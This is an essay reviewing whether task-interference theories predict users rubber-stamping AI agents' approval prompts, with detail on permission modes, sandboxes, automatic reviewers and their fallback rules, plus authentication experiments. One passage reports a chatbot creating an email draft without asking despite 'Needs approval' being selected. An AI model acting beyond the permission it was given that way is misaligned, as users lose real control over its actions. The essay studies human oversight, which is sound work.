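# Approval prompts for AI agents as interruptions: can dual-task models predict when users rubber-stamp them?

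## What an approval prompt asks of a person who is busy with something else

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Because some actions are hard to undo, many agents stop before acting and ask a person to allow or refuse the next step. This request is called an approval prompt. It protects people only if they check the action before they answer, but it often arrives while they are doing something else. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses the term "approval fatigue" in its engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) to describe how, after many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

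Cognitive psychologists have models of how one task interferes with another, and security researchers have used them to study people who must type a password or answer a security warning in the middle of other work. An approval prompt looks similar, but how well the models apply depends on what the person must do to answer it.

### One prompt, from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a project's tests fail, then turns to a half-written email to a customer. The agent reads some files, which needs no permission, and concludes that stale build output is the cause. It proposes the shell command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"`, which would run with the developer's own access rights and delete whatever folder BUILD_DIR stands for. The agent then pauses and shows the command in the terminal with a short list of possible answers. The developer notices it, perhaps at once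 and perhaps ten minutes later, reads it, picks an answer and goes back to the email.

The email is the primary task, the work the person is trying to get done when the prompt appears. Answering the prompt is the secondary task.

The user can usually choose "allow once", "always allow" or refuse. "Always allow" also approves later commands that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI, in an account of its own use of its coding agent Codex, says users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for a shell command in Claude Code's manual mode can also let the user approve that command and have a model review later ones. The developer with the unfinished email therefore has to decide about one deletion, but is also offered an option that will stop the interruptions.

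The developer cannot check the deletion from the command alone, because it does not show which folder BUILD_DIR stands for. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks this kind of forced delete when the conversation it is given never assigns the variable a value, because the target is then unknown. A person who reads only the prompt does not know the target either. To check it, the developer has to remember or look up the project's settings, then compare the folder with what they asked the agent to do. Other commands also require information that is not in the command. For example, sending code to a shared repository can be routine or a leak, depending on whether outsiders can read that repository.

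### Interruption, or two tasks at once

A driver who talks while steering is doing two tasks at once, and the tasks compete from moment to moment for the same mental resources. Psychologists call the resulting loss of speed or accuracy dual-task interference. In an interruption, one task stops, another takes its place, and the first resumes later. People then lose time or make errors mainly in leaving the first task, remembering where it stood, and picking it up again. Psychologists call the extra time or errors after a change of task a switch cost.

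An approval prompt mostly fits the second pattern, with two complications. The person may keep working and answer later, but the agent sits idle until they do. And a developer who answers quickly to avoid losing track of the email is still keeping it in mind while reading the command, so for those few seconds they are also doing two things at once.

Whether an approval prompt interrupts someone depends on what they were doing. For a developer watching the agent work, the agent's session is the primary task, so the prompt is a step in that task and the context needed to judge it is fresh. The prompt clearly imposes a change of task only on someone doing unrelated work. The prompt can look identical in both cases, and ordinary records do not distinguish them. For example, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the events that Codex can export. These include whether a proposed action was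 approved and whether the user or the configuration decided, but not what else the user was doing.

Users often seem to be doing unrelated work when a prompt arrives. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, write that one request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts, so the developer keeps switching between the agent's actions and their own work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the load at dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often in the middle of projects. Both describe typical use, but neither measures how often the user was busy with something else. Users do have an incentive to work on other things, though, and it grows the longer an agent can run alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* criticizes the older default because its frequent prompts kept users from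 starting a large task and walking away.

### Telling a rubber stamp from a quick yes

Rubber-stamping means approving a request without checking it well enough to tell a harmful action from a harmless one. Two rates measure it. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the person refuses, and the false refusal rate, *f*, is the share of legitimate actions that the person refuses. Someone who checks well has a high *c* and a low *f*. A pure rubber-stamper approves nearly everything regardless of the action, so both rates are about equal and close to zero.

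The approval rate is the easiest thing for companies to measure, but it depends on both of these quantities and on a third, the prevalence *p*, which is the share of prompts that concern a harmful or unauthorised action.

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A careful user refuses all 5, along with 25 legitimate actions, perhaps out of caution or because another approach seemed better. A second user refuses 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, which is also the rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code, but the careful user's catch rate is 100% and the second user's is about 3%. When most requests are harmless, a high approval rate is expected and can't be used to tell these two users apart.

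Response time does not reliably separate careful approvals from rubber stamps. A developer who has run the project's test command a thousand times can recognise it at a glance, so an approval after half a second may follow a good check. Someone watching the session may have decided before the prompt appeared. A slow approval may only mean that the person was out of the room and then pressed the key without reading. The question is whether the same person, in the same state, would have refused a harmful command in the same place. A single approval can't answer this. Researchers need a set of decisions in which the harmful actions are known, and they generally have to plant those actions themselves.

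Whether an action is "unauthorised" is also hard to judge because it depends on what the user wanted. This is central to Wang and colleagues' case for keeping people involved. They argue that instructions such as "fix this bug" leave out context that no model can recover, so only the user can say whether an action matches the user's intent. That is a good argument for asking, but it assumes that people consult their intent when they answer, which they do not do when they rubber-stamp.

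### Permission arrangements in late 2026

The oldest and simplest arrangement is for the user to approve each action. Until 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file edit and shell command, and its manual mode still stops before most of them. The other arrangements in use all reduce the number of prompts by moving the decision to another time or to someone or something else.

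Standing rules move the decision earlier. The user states once that certain commands may always run, must always prompt, or may never run. A narrow rule, such as one allowing the project's own test command, removes a prompt that would have caught little. A broad rule can remove nearly all protection. For example, allowing every command that begins with `python` lets the agent run any program it writes in that language. Claude Code sets such broad rules aside when a session enters automatic review, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* also warns that broad rules often remove the boundary the reviewer should enforce.

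A sandbox is a limit that the operating system enforces on what a command can reach, regardless of how the command is written. Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. By default, the agent can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without confirmation, but it has no network access. A prompt appears when the agent tries to go beyond those limits. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same user-controlled limits on files and network in November. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but it is separate from the permission system. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands still go through the usual permission steps unless the user chooses otherwise.

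Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one large one. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, writes out what it intends to do and waits. The user can then approve the plan and leave later decisions to automatic review, approve it but inspect each edit, or send it back with comments. The timing suits an interruption, since the user may still be thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar, settling ambiguities before the work starts. But the user is approving intentions, before the agent issues the commands to carry them out. Users can also approve a plan by accident, because the key combination that normally leaves plan mode approves the plan if the approval prompt is open.

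Under automatic review, a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and by late November it was the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The user's rules apply first. Reading and ordinary edits inside the project folder then pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to a separate model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the contents of files or web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, manual prompts return. Approving the prompted action switches automatic review back on.

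OpenAI's comparable reviewer for Codex has the opposite default. Requests to cross the sandbox boundary go to the user unless the user turns on Auto-review. OpenAI's more recent guidance recommends asking for approval for most tasks, and users of its desktop app must enable the alternatives in settings before they can select them.

The table also includes products that Michael and Roesner (2026) tested by hand in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Those entries may be out of date, since Anthropic announced in October that automatic review would become the default in most of its apps.

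| Product | Who decides by default | What reaches the user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive (November 2026) | A reviewing model | Actions the user's rules reserve; prompts after repeated blocks | Anthropic |
| Codex (mid-2026) | The user, at the sandbox boundary | Network access and edits outside the project folder | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, chat mode (June 2026) | The user | Every action that a permission covers | Michael and Roesner |
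| ChatGPT, agent mode (June 2026) | No permission setting for its remote browser | No chance to approve or deny its actions | Michael and Roesner |
| Claude chatbot (June 2026) | The user, and sometimes a model without notice | Some of the actions marked "Needs approval" | Michael and Roesner |

In the last row, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it. A user who selected "Needs approval" could wrongly believe that they were checking everything.

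Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed in the research literature. Only three relied on asking the user about individual actions as they arose, whereas four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time. They conclude that commercial products often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely see into or control. Wang and colleagues examined a different 21 systems, all in production as of April 2026, and found approval at run time in 15, configurable limits on scope in 16 and written policies in 14. They also reported that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The defaults introduced in August have left that finding largely out of date, although Claude Code still keeps a person as the last resort.

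Automatic review reduces the number of approval prompts and changes which ones remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and 3 did with the reviewer in place. A larger share of those three may be dangerous, since they had already failed one check. But according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks occur mostly because the reviewer lacks context about the user's systems, which would make many of the remaining prompts false alarms. Either way, the user now gets a rare and relatively hard question, probably after a long stretch of unrelated work.

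### What a forecast would have to predict

Models of task interference usually predict lost time and added errors. For the developer with the email, they might predict how long the prompt delays the email, or how many mistakes the developer makes in it afterwards. Both effects matter, but rubber-stamping is a failure in the secondary task, and it can make the primary task go better. A developer who approves the deletion unread is back at the email within a second or two. A model could predict the effect on the email very accurately without predicting whether the wrong folder was deleted.

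The question is whether dual-task models can predict the catch rate and the false refusal rate, or only how much prompts disrupt the primary task. Poor checking could also have causes other than interference from the primary task. People may respond less to a prompt they have seen many times without consequence (habituation). They may have concluded, correctly, that nearly every request is harmless. Or they may not understand the command, which Trębacz and colleagues list as a cause alongside fatigue. To help separate these explanations, researchers could give the same people the same mix of commands, once while they are busy with other work and once while they have nothing else to do. If people miss as many harmful commands when idle, interference is not causing the misses.

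## Theories of task interference and what each predicts for an approval prompt

Psychologists have studied poorer performance on the interrupted task far more than bad decisions on the interrupting one, which limits what the main theories can predict about rubber-stamping. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) said that no research had examined how dual-task interference affects the interrupting task, though this overlooks at least one experiment on drivers.

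### Switch costs and resumption lags

The switch cost is the simplest measure of how much changing tasks slows people down. In a typical experiment, people do a series of short tasks, and the researcher subtracts their average response time when the task repeats from their average when it changes. If those averages are 700 ms and 900 ms, the switch cost is 200 ms.

An interruption creates two delays that should be measured separately. The interruption lag is the time between an alert and the start of the interrupting task, such as the seconds when a phone is ringing and nobody has picked it up. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interrupting task and the first action on the original one. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London task*, found that people solving a puzzle by moving pieces one at a time took longer to resume after longer interruptions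 and after more complex ones. A model that assigns every approval prompt the same switch cost would therefore treat a two-second glance and a half-minute check as equally disruptive, which they probably aren't.

### The central bottleneck

According to the bottleneck theory, people can perceive two things at once and often move two limbs at once, but can choose only one response at a time. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, compares this to a bank with one teller. A second customer can fill out a deposit slip while waiting, but the teller won't serve them until the first customer has finished.

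The main evidence is an effect called the psychological refractory period. A person sees or hears two stimuli in quick succession and must respond to each. The shorter the gap between the stimuli, the slower the second response. To predict by how much, divide each task into perception (A), central processing (B) and carrying out the response (C), and let SOA (stimulus onset asynchrony) be the gap between the two stimuli. Central processing for the second task cannot start until the first task has finished with it, so the second response is late by

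delay = max(0, A1 + B1 − SOA − A2)

Suppose the developer from the earlier example sees a typing error in the email, and an approval prompt appears 50 ms later. For both tasks, perception takes 100 ms, central processing 200 ms and the keypress 100 ms. The developer's central processing is busy with the typing error until 300 ms after they saw it. They have perceived the prompt by 150 ms, so it waits another 150 ms for central processing, and the response to it takes 550 ms instead of 400 ms. If the prompt appears at least 200 ms after the typing error, there is no delay.

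Psychologists take the theory seriously because it also makes less obvious predictions. If the prompt is faint and takes 50 ms longer to perceive, the answer comes no later, because the developer was waiting anyway. If the choice itself takes 100 ms longer, the answer comes 100 ms later whatever the gap. Experiments mostly support these predictions. McCann and Johnston, whose work Pashler reviews, made the second task harder by scrambling which key went with which shape. This slowed the second response by about 60 ms at both short and long gaps. In one experiment by Pashler and Christian, finishing the first task with three keypresses instead of one took 489 ms longer, but only 64 ms of that delay carried over to the second task.

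The predicted losses for an approval prompt are small. The equation gives the delay for whichever response comes second, whether to the email or to the prompt. This delay cannot exceed A1 + B1, the time needed to perceive the first stimulus and choose a response to it, and most of the tasks Pashler reviews take less than a second from start to finish.

A real check involves many central operations. Pashler concludes that the bottleneck covers memory retrieval and some careful comparisons as well as the choice of a response, and the developer needs both retrieval and comparison to work out which folder the command would delete. If they kept composing the email throughout, and each of 20 steps in the check waited 150 ms, the check would take 3 seconds longer, but every step would still happen. The equation describes how long steps wait, and waiting doesn't in itself make an answer wrong. In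 one of Pashler's experiments, people responded to a tone while searching a briefly flashed display for a green T among green Os and red Ts. They found the green T almost as accurately when the tasks overlapped as when they didn't. An agent will normally wait for its answer, so delays of this size can't explain why someone approves a dangerous command. They could matter if the developer stops checking after a fixed time, but then the decision to stop causes the miss.

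The main objection to the theory is that the bottleneck may be a habit or a strategy. In *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), Meyer and Kieras fitted the same kind of reaction-time data with a model in which people can apply the rules for two tasks at once. The experiments in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* support them, since at least some participants did two tasks together with almost no loss after fairly modest practice. The talk *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2003) disputed such claims. The dispute matters little for approvals, because if practice removes the bottleneck, the delays get even shorter and explain even less.

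### Capacity sharing

Central processing may be able to serve two tasks at once, but more slowly. Kahneman proposed a single limited pool of mental capacity in 1973, and Tombu and Jolicoeur developed the idea into a precise alternative to the bottleneck model in 2003. In their version, when both tasks need central capacity, the first task gets a share *s* and the second gets the rest.

Write D for the bottleneck delay, which was 150 ms in the example. When the developer is ready to think about the prompt, D milliseconds of central work remain on the email. At share *s*, that work now takes D/*s*. In the meantime the prompt has received (1 − *s*) × D/*s* of processing, and afterwards it gets full capacity. If the email finishes first, this gives

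extra time on the first task = D × (1 − *s*)/*s*

extra time on the second task = D

With *s* = 0.75, the correction to the email is 50 ms late and the answer to the prompt is 150 ms late. With *s* = 1, the model becomes the bottleneck model. The second response is equally late whatever the value of *s*, because the prompt's head start exactly offsets the time it loses by sharing. Only the first response can distinguish the two theories, and the evidence on it is mixed. Pashler reports that the first response often hardly changes with the gap but sometimes slows down. Jenkins and colleagues, summarising brain-imaging research, found support for both theories.

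At the scale of milliseconds, then, capacity sharing predicts no more bad approvals than the bottleneck does. It is more useful over several seconds. Suppose a proper check of the deletion needs 10 seconds of full attention, and the developer gives the prompt half their capacity for 4 seconds. The check gets the equivalent of 2 seconds of full attention, and the email loses the same amount. The catch rate then depends on how much of the danger a person can spot with a fifth of a proper check. Early capacity theorists proposed curves relating performance to the capacity a task receives, and analysed them with tools from economics. Predicting the catch rate for approvals would require measuring such a curve.

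Capacity theory takes the share and the stopping time as inputs, so it can't predict either of them. People have a good deal of control over both. They can process two tasks more or less in parallel when told to, and without instructions they tend to choose some overlap even though it makes their performance worse. The usual complaint about capacity theories is that they are too flexible, since a researcher who can choose *s* after seeing the data can fit many different results.

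### Multiple resources

Everyday experience suggests that it matters which tasks people combine. Driving while listening to the radio is easier than driving while reading. Wickens, whose theory dates from 1980, explained this by dividing capacity into several pools. Tasks compete more if they use the same sense (sight or hearing), the same kind of material (verbal or spatial) or the same stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or responding). A later computational version adds up two parts:

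interference = total demand of both tasks + a penalty for each resource they share

By this scoring, writing an email while answering a text prompt is about the worst combination, since both require reading, verbal thought and the hands. A spoken prompt with a spoken answer would free the eyes and hands but still compete with the email for verbal capacity. Someone adjusting a diagram would have more verbal capacity left for the command in the prompt than someone writing. The theory predicts that both the primary task and the approval decision suffer most when the primary task is reading or writing, but it does not predict how people divide the loss between the two.

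Some evidence suggests that this kind of combination reduces accuracy. *Human Error in Information Security* (Williams, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people sorted phishing emails from legitimate ones less accurately while they filled in a survey on the other half of the screen. Sorting errors are much closer to rubber-stamping than slow keypresses are. But both tasks involved reading, so multiple resources and a single shared pool explain the result equally well. Comparing the survey with an equally demanding task that used little reading would help to distinguish the two theories.

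Pashler's review also reports findings that a theory of separate pools has trouble explaining. The second response is delayed even when one stimulus is a sound and the other a picture, or when one response uses the voice and the other a foot. He found no clear evidence that the delay is larger when both stimuli use the same sense. He makes an exception for difficult perceptual judgements, where using the same sense matters and performance suffers more in accuracy than in speed. Spotting one wrong character in a long command might be such a case. For most approvals, though, a bigger problem is that the theory describes tasks done at the same time. A developer who stops typing to read the command has removed most of the overlap, except for whatever they are still trying to remember.

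### Memory for goals

The cost of an interruption is partly a memory problem. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat an intention, such as "next, explain the refund", as an ordinary memory that fades when nobody uses it. Earlier models had assumed a stack of goals in which the most recent unfinished one was always available. Altmann and Trafton dropped the stack and gave each goal an activation *m*:

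*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since they formed it. While someone concentrates on a goal, they can retrieve it about once every 100 ms, so activation rises quickly. When they turn to something else, *n* stops increasing while *T* keeps growing, so activation falls. If activation is below a threshold of zero, an attempt to recall the goal usually fails.

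The table applies this equation to a developer who concentrates on the next point in the email for 0.5, 1.5 or 3 seconds, then deals with a prompt without thinking about the email. *T* is in steps of 100 ms, the unit that matches Altmann and Trafton's description of goals dropping below the threshold.

| Concentration before the prompt | Activation when the prompt starts | After 5 seconds | After 30 seconds |
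|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds (*n* = 5) | 0.80 | −0.39 | −1.25 |
| 1.5 seconds (*n* = 15) | 1.35 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| 3 seconds (*n* = 30) | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, *T* is 15 steps when the prompt starts, 65 after a 5-second prompt and 315 after a 30-second one. Activation also fluctuates randomly. With the amount of noise Altmann and Trafton use, a single attempt to recall the point would succeed about 89% of the time after 5 seconds and 36% after 30. Rubber-stamping the prompt therefore disrupts the email very little, while checking it carefully could easily make the developer lose their place.

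Frequent prompts make this worse, because each one leaves behind a goal of its own. Altmann and Trafton define an interference level, the activation of the strongest competing goal, as

interference level = ln *n* − ½ ln *t* − *s* ln(1/(2*s*) − 1)

where *t* is the time between new goals and *s* is now the amount of noise, which they set at 0.3. If each prompt gets 1.5 seconds of concentration, the interference level is about 0.71 when prompts arrive every 7 seconds and −0.37 when they arrive once a minute. The email goal, at 0.62 after a 5-second prompt, would lose to an old prompt in the rapid series and win in the slow one. With only half a second of concentration on each prompt, the interference level in the rapid series also drops, to about −0.39. The email goal would then win there too.

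A reminder can bring back a fading goal, but only if the person noticed the two together before the interruption. For the email, the half-finished sentence on the screen is a good reminder. The interruption lag gives people time to make the connection. In an experiment by Trafton and colleagues, people who had an 8-second warning resumed their task faster than people who had none. By the last of three 20-minute sessions, the people without a warning had almost caught up, with resumption lags of about 4.3 seconds against 3.7. Unlike a dialog box that takes over the screen, an agent that waits quietly for an answer gives the developer as much warning as they want, since they can finish the sentence first.

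Resuming at the wrong step may do more harm than resuming late. Williams and colleagues interviewed nine university employees who handled sensitive information. One meant to remove someone from an email's "cc" line but was interrupted and then forgot, which broke confidentiality. For the developer in the example, a prompt about a folder could similarly lead to a mistake in a customer's email.

Applied this way, memory for goals does not predict whether the developer should have approved the deletion. But to answer a prompt, the developer must also recall what they wanted the agent to do, a goal they may have set aside much earlier. If they concentrated on the instruction for 3 seconds and then spent 10 minutes on email, the goal's activation would be about −0.95, and they would recall it without a reminder about 4% of the time. They would recall a project setting they use every day much more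 reliably, because they have retrieved it so often.

The proposed command is often a poor reminder of the developer's original intention, because the agent came up with it after the developer had turned away, so the developer never saw the two together. Showing the developer's own instruction next to the command would satisfy the theory's conditions. Memory for goals therefore predicts that catch rates fall as agents work alone for longer, and that repeating the user's words in the prompt should help. This extends the theory well beyond the Tower of Hanoi puzzle on which Altmann and Trafton tested it. In that puzzle, goals arose about every 7 seconds, and their model gave a rough but reasonable estimate of how long people spent on each.

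Altmann and Trafton describe the calculation as a set of approximations and "undoubtedly incomplete". Other researchers have disagreed about whether longer interruptions always do more damage, and Hodgetts and Jones concluded that limits on processing may matter as much as the passage of time. In *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, Trafton and Harrison (2023) extended the theory to remembering to do something later and fitted it to data from a classic experiment. A developer who puts off a prompt has this kind of task, because they have to remember that the agent is still waiting.

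### Threaded cognition and the problem state

*Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum* (Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst, 2009) combines memory for goals, which covers what happens after people stop one task, with the bottleneck theory, which covers what happens when they do two at once. The combined theory, threaded cognition, treats the mind as a set of modules for functions such as vision, hearing, hand movements, speech and memory. The modules run in parallel, but each serves one task at a time. A task takes a module it needs when that module is free and releases it as soon as it has finished. A central module takes 50 ms to select each step and acts roughly as Pashler's bottleneck.

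The module that matters most for approvals holds the problem state, which is the partial result a person is working on, such as an intermediate sum or the half-formed point of a sentence. It holds only one problem state at a time, so if both tasks need it, the person must move one into memory and retrieve it later, which takes time and can fail. Borst and Taatgen tested this by having people switch between subtraction and text entry, using versions of each task that did or did not require keeping something in mind. Interference increased when both tasks required it. They found the same pattern when people combined driving with navigation.

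Whether a prompt needs the problem state depends on how the person answers it. The developer doesn't need it to press "allow" without reading or to recognise the project's usual test command, but does need it to work out where BUILD_DIR points and compare that folder with the original request. A proper check therefore pushes the email out of the developer's mind, which rubber-stamping avoids.

The developer can protect their place in the email by silently repeating the next point while dealing with the prompt. Salvucci and colleagues simulated this for a 5-second interruption. The model took 71 ms to recover its place after 14 repetitions, 326 ms after 5, and 707 ms after 2. In a separate simulation with no warning and no repetition, retrieval failed after 1 second and the model had to work out its place again from the screen.

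But repetition uses resources that the check needs. Each repetition takes one 50 ms central step and then perhaps 200 to 500 ms of memory retrieval, so someone who repeats the point continuously keeps their memory busy 80 to 90% of the time. That leaves little time to recall anything about the project. Of the five theories, this one gives the clearest reason to expect interference to make the decision itself worse, because trying to hold on to the primary task impairs a check that relies on memory much more than one that relies on visible information.

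Salvucci and Beltowska measured an effect of this kind in a driving simulator. People steered and braked slightly but measurably worse while remembering a list of numbers than when they only drove. Jenkins and colleagues overlooked this experiment. We can't infer from small losses in steering how many harmful commands a person would approve, though. Driving also requires a constant stream of quick actions, while an approval usually requires one slow one.

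Threaded cognition originally assumed that several goals could stay active without fading, which contradicted the memory-for-goals theory. Salvucci and colleagues resolved the conflict by separating the goal that directs a task from the information the task needs, and letting only the information fade. The simulated interruptions used generic placeholder tasks, so the millisecond figures are not forecasts for real prompts. Researchers still disagree about where interference arises. Held, Rieger and Borst (2022), in *Multitasking While Driving*, asked whether steering and remembering interfere with each other in a central control process or in the problem state.

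Even the losses these theories were built to explain can be predicted only roughly. Iqbal and Bailey tried to predict resumption lags from three factors: where in the task the interruption came, how hard the next step was and how much information people had to carry over. Together these factors explained only 26% of the variation, although Salvucci and colleagues note that their theory accounts for all three.

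### How much effort people give a check

Interference accounts for only part of the time a user loses to a careful check. Suppose a developer receives 50 prompts in a day, each needing a 20-second check, and takes 4 seconds to resume work after each one, close to the lags Trafton and colleagues measured. Resuming work would take a little over 3 minutes in total, and the checks would take almost 17. A developer with nothing else to do would lose no time resuming work but would still have a reason to skip the checks, especially if nearly every earlier request had been harmless.

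That reason doesn't appear in any of the equations above. They have terms for waiting, sharing and forgetting, but none for how likely the person thinks a harmful command is or how much they would mind approving one. Salvucci and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, that their theory explains little about how people plan and schedule tasks over longer periods. Meyer and Kieras's model comes closest because people in it choose how to coordinate two tasks, but those choices concern the order of responses within a second or so.

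Two explanations for missed commands therefore remain plausible, and they suggest different remedies. If people forget what they asked for, showing them their original instruction should raise the catch rate, even without a new incentive to be careful. If they remember but have decided that checking isn't worth the time, that reminder should have little effect, but a reward for catching harmful commands should help a lot. Both could be true of the same person at once, so an experiment would need to vary the reminder and the reward separately.

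## Models and experiments on authentication as an interruption

Security researchers have applied these theories to authentication, in which a person proves their identity to a computer, for example with a password or a fingerprint. People usually log in because they want to do something else, such as read an email or pay a bill, so the login interrupts them. *The usability canary in the security coal mine* (Glass, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2016) presents a model, based on research on switch costs, that estimates where in a longer process a login would disrupt people least.

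### The airport kiosk model

Designers could already estimate how long a login takes with tools that add up standard times for keypresses and mental pauses. Those tools give the same time for a password wherever it appears, and Glass and colleagues wanted the estimate to depend on the tasks before and after it. Their example is an imaginary airport check-in kiosk with 13 tasks, such as choosing a seat, confirming that a bag contains nothing forbidden, and attaching a luggage tag. One of the tasks is authentication, for which the designer can choose a passport scan, a payment card, typed passport details or a password.

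In the model, each task has one dominant mental resource out of five. Visual working memory holds and processes the information a person needs at the moment, such as when judging the size of a bag. Procedural memory prepares sequences of movements, such as scanning a passport. Declarative recall retrieves stored information, such as a password. Semantic recognition determines whether a fact is already in memory, and episodic recognition does the same for events the person has experienced.

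Moving from one resource to another has a cost, which the researchers took from published experiments on reaction times. They express it as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A few of their values are:

| From | To | Cost (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual working memory | Procedural memory or declarative recall | 0.495 |
| Procedural memory | Semantic or episodic recognition | 0.699 |
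| Declarative recall | Semantic or episodic recognition | 0.482 |
| Semantic or episodic recognition | Declarative recall | 1.078 |

The costs can be lopsided. Going from recognition to recall costs more than twice as much as going back.

Other rules add to the switch cost depending on how familiar and how complex each task is, both rated from 1 to 5. Switching to a more familiar task adds 0.42. The usual explanation for this counterintuitive rule is that people suppress their habits while doing something unfamiliar, and the suppression carries over. Switching to a less complex task adds 1.63, or 2.92 if the person does the task voluntarily. Two smaller rules cover changes of input device and recent practice. The sums below leave out the recent-practice rule because it depends on every earlier step.

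Suppose the kiosk asks for a password after the booking reference and before the question about forbidden items. The password is more familiar than the booking reference, and all three tasks have the same complexity, so

0.495 + 0.42 + 0.482 = 1.40

Now put the password after the luggage size check and before the offer of an extra bag. Each task is less complex than the one before it, and buying a bag is voluntary:

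(0.495 + 0.42 + 1.63) + (0.482 + 2.92) = 5.95

The total for a passport scan is 0.495 + 1.63 + 0.699 = 2.82 in either position. By these rules, the password is better than the scan in the first position but much worse in the second.

Finding the best order by hand would take far too long, so the researchers wrote the problem as a weighted constraint satisfaction problem. Each of the 13 positions is a variable, and each task is a value that a position can take. Hard constraints require every task to appear once and after its prerequisites. For example, the traveller must enter a booking reference before choosing a seat. Breaking a hard constraint has infinite cost. The switch costs are soft constraints, which the solver may accept but tries to keep low. It looks for the permitted order that minimises

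total cost = cost(1→2) + cost(2→3) + … + cost(12→13)

The next table shows the lowest total Glass and colleagues report for each form of authentication. The last column sums only the costs of switching mental resources in the same order.

| Authentication method | Reported total | Resource changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Passport scan | 5.53 | 3.73 |
| Payment card | 5.88 | 3.97 |
| Typed passport details | 8.18 | 3.46 |
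| Password | 8.42 | 3.17 |

The password has the highest total, but resource changes contribute less to it than to any other method's total. Each order is the best one under all the rules together, so the last column isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Still, the password's high total must come from the other rules, which depend on the ratings for familiarity and complexity. The researchers used their own judgement to assign those ratings as an illustration, and said that designers would need worksheets to rate tasks consistently.

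The published rules also don't reproduce the published totals. In the payment-card order, complexity falls three times, which should add at least 4.89 and bring the total to 8.86 instead of the published 5.88. Presumably the program applied the complexity rule more narrowly than the paper describes.

Even if the totals were exact, they would be hard to use. Glass and colleagues could not convert them into seconds, and they did not count the tasks themselves, so a slow login would score well if it fitted easily between the tasks before and after it. The solver also orders tasks without regard to their meaning. Three of its four orders put choosing the return seat before choosing the outbound one, and all four have the traveller choose a seat after printing the boarding pass.

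### Testing the kiosk

To test the model, the researchers built a mock kiosk with a touchscreen and two dispensers. They recruited 40 people to check in using the task order the model rated best and 20 to use the one it rated worst. Each person checked in three times. Authentication was not among the ten tasks, so the experiment tested whether task order matters but could not show whether the model ranks passwords and passport scans correctly.

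People with the best order finished faster (*p* = 0.03) and were quicker on 8 of the 10 tasks. They were also slightly more satisfied, but that difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.149). The paper nevertheless concludes that people were more satisfied with the best order. Some support for this comes from people who hadn't used a kiosk in the past year, who came to like the best order more over the three rounds.

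It isn't clear that mental resources explain the faster times. Changes of resource total 2.30 in the best order and 2.86 in the worst, a modest gap. The orders differ much more in complexity, which falls once in the best order and five times in the worst. In the worst order, people also confirm their details, attach a luggage tag and then go back to the screen to choose a seat, which would probably slow anyone down, whatever the theory. Professional designers who suggested their own orders came closer to the model's best order than to its worst, so designers may be able to get much of the same improvement by using common sense. A more direct test would have kept the other tasks in a sensible order and moved only the login.

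### Logging in during a conversation

In a 2019 experiment, Subils, Perez and colleagues asked 43 students to repeat spoken words, as a stand-in for a conversation, while a laptop interrupted them with requests to authenticate (*A Dual-Task Interference Game-Based Experimental Framework for Comparing the Usability of Authentication*). The students used passwords on a laptop and a phone, a fingerprint on the phone, and coauthentication, which relies on secret keys stored on the user's devices. They earned two points for each correct word and ten for each successful login, and each student's best score in six five-minute games determined their pay.

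If two tasks interfere, logins should take longer during the game. Nearly all of them got faster:

| Method | Median time alone | Median time in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Password, laptop | 8.12 s | 5.13 s |
| Password, phone | 8.75 s | 4.99 s |
| Fingerprint, phone | 2.28 s | 1.17 s |
| Coauthentication, laptop | 0.63 s | 0.49 s |
| Coauthentication, phone | 0.92 s | 0.61 s |

Practice is the most likely reason. The students always logged in without the game first, using each method only twice and without time pressure. They then typed the same assigned password repeatedly over half an hour of play. Subils and colleagues give the same explanation, and their error data fit it. More than 60% of the failed logins in the game came in the first two of the six rounds, compared with the third expected if failures were spread evenly.

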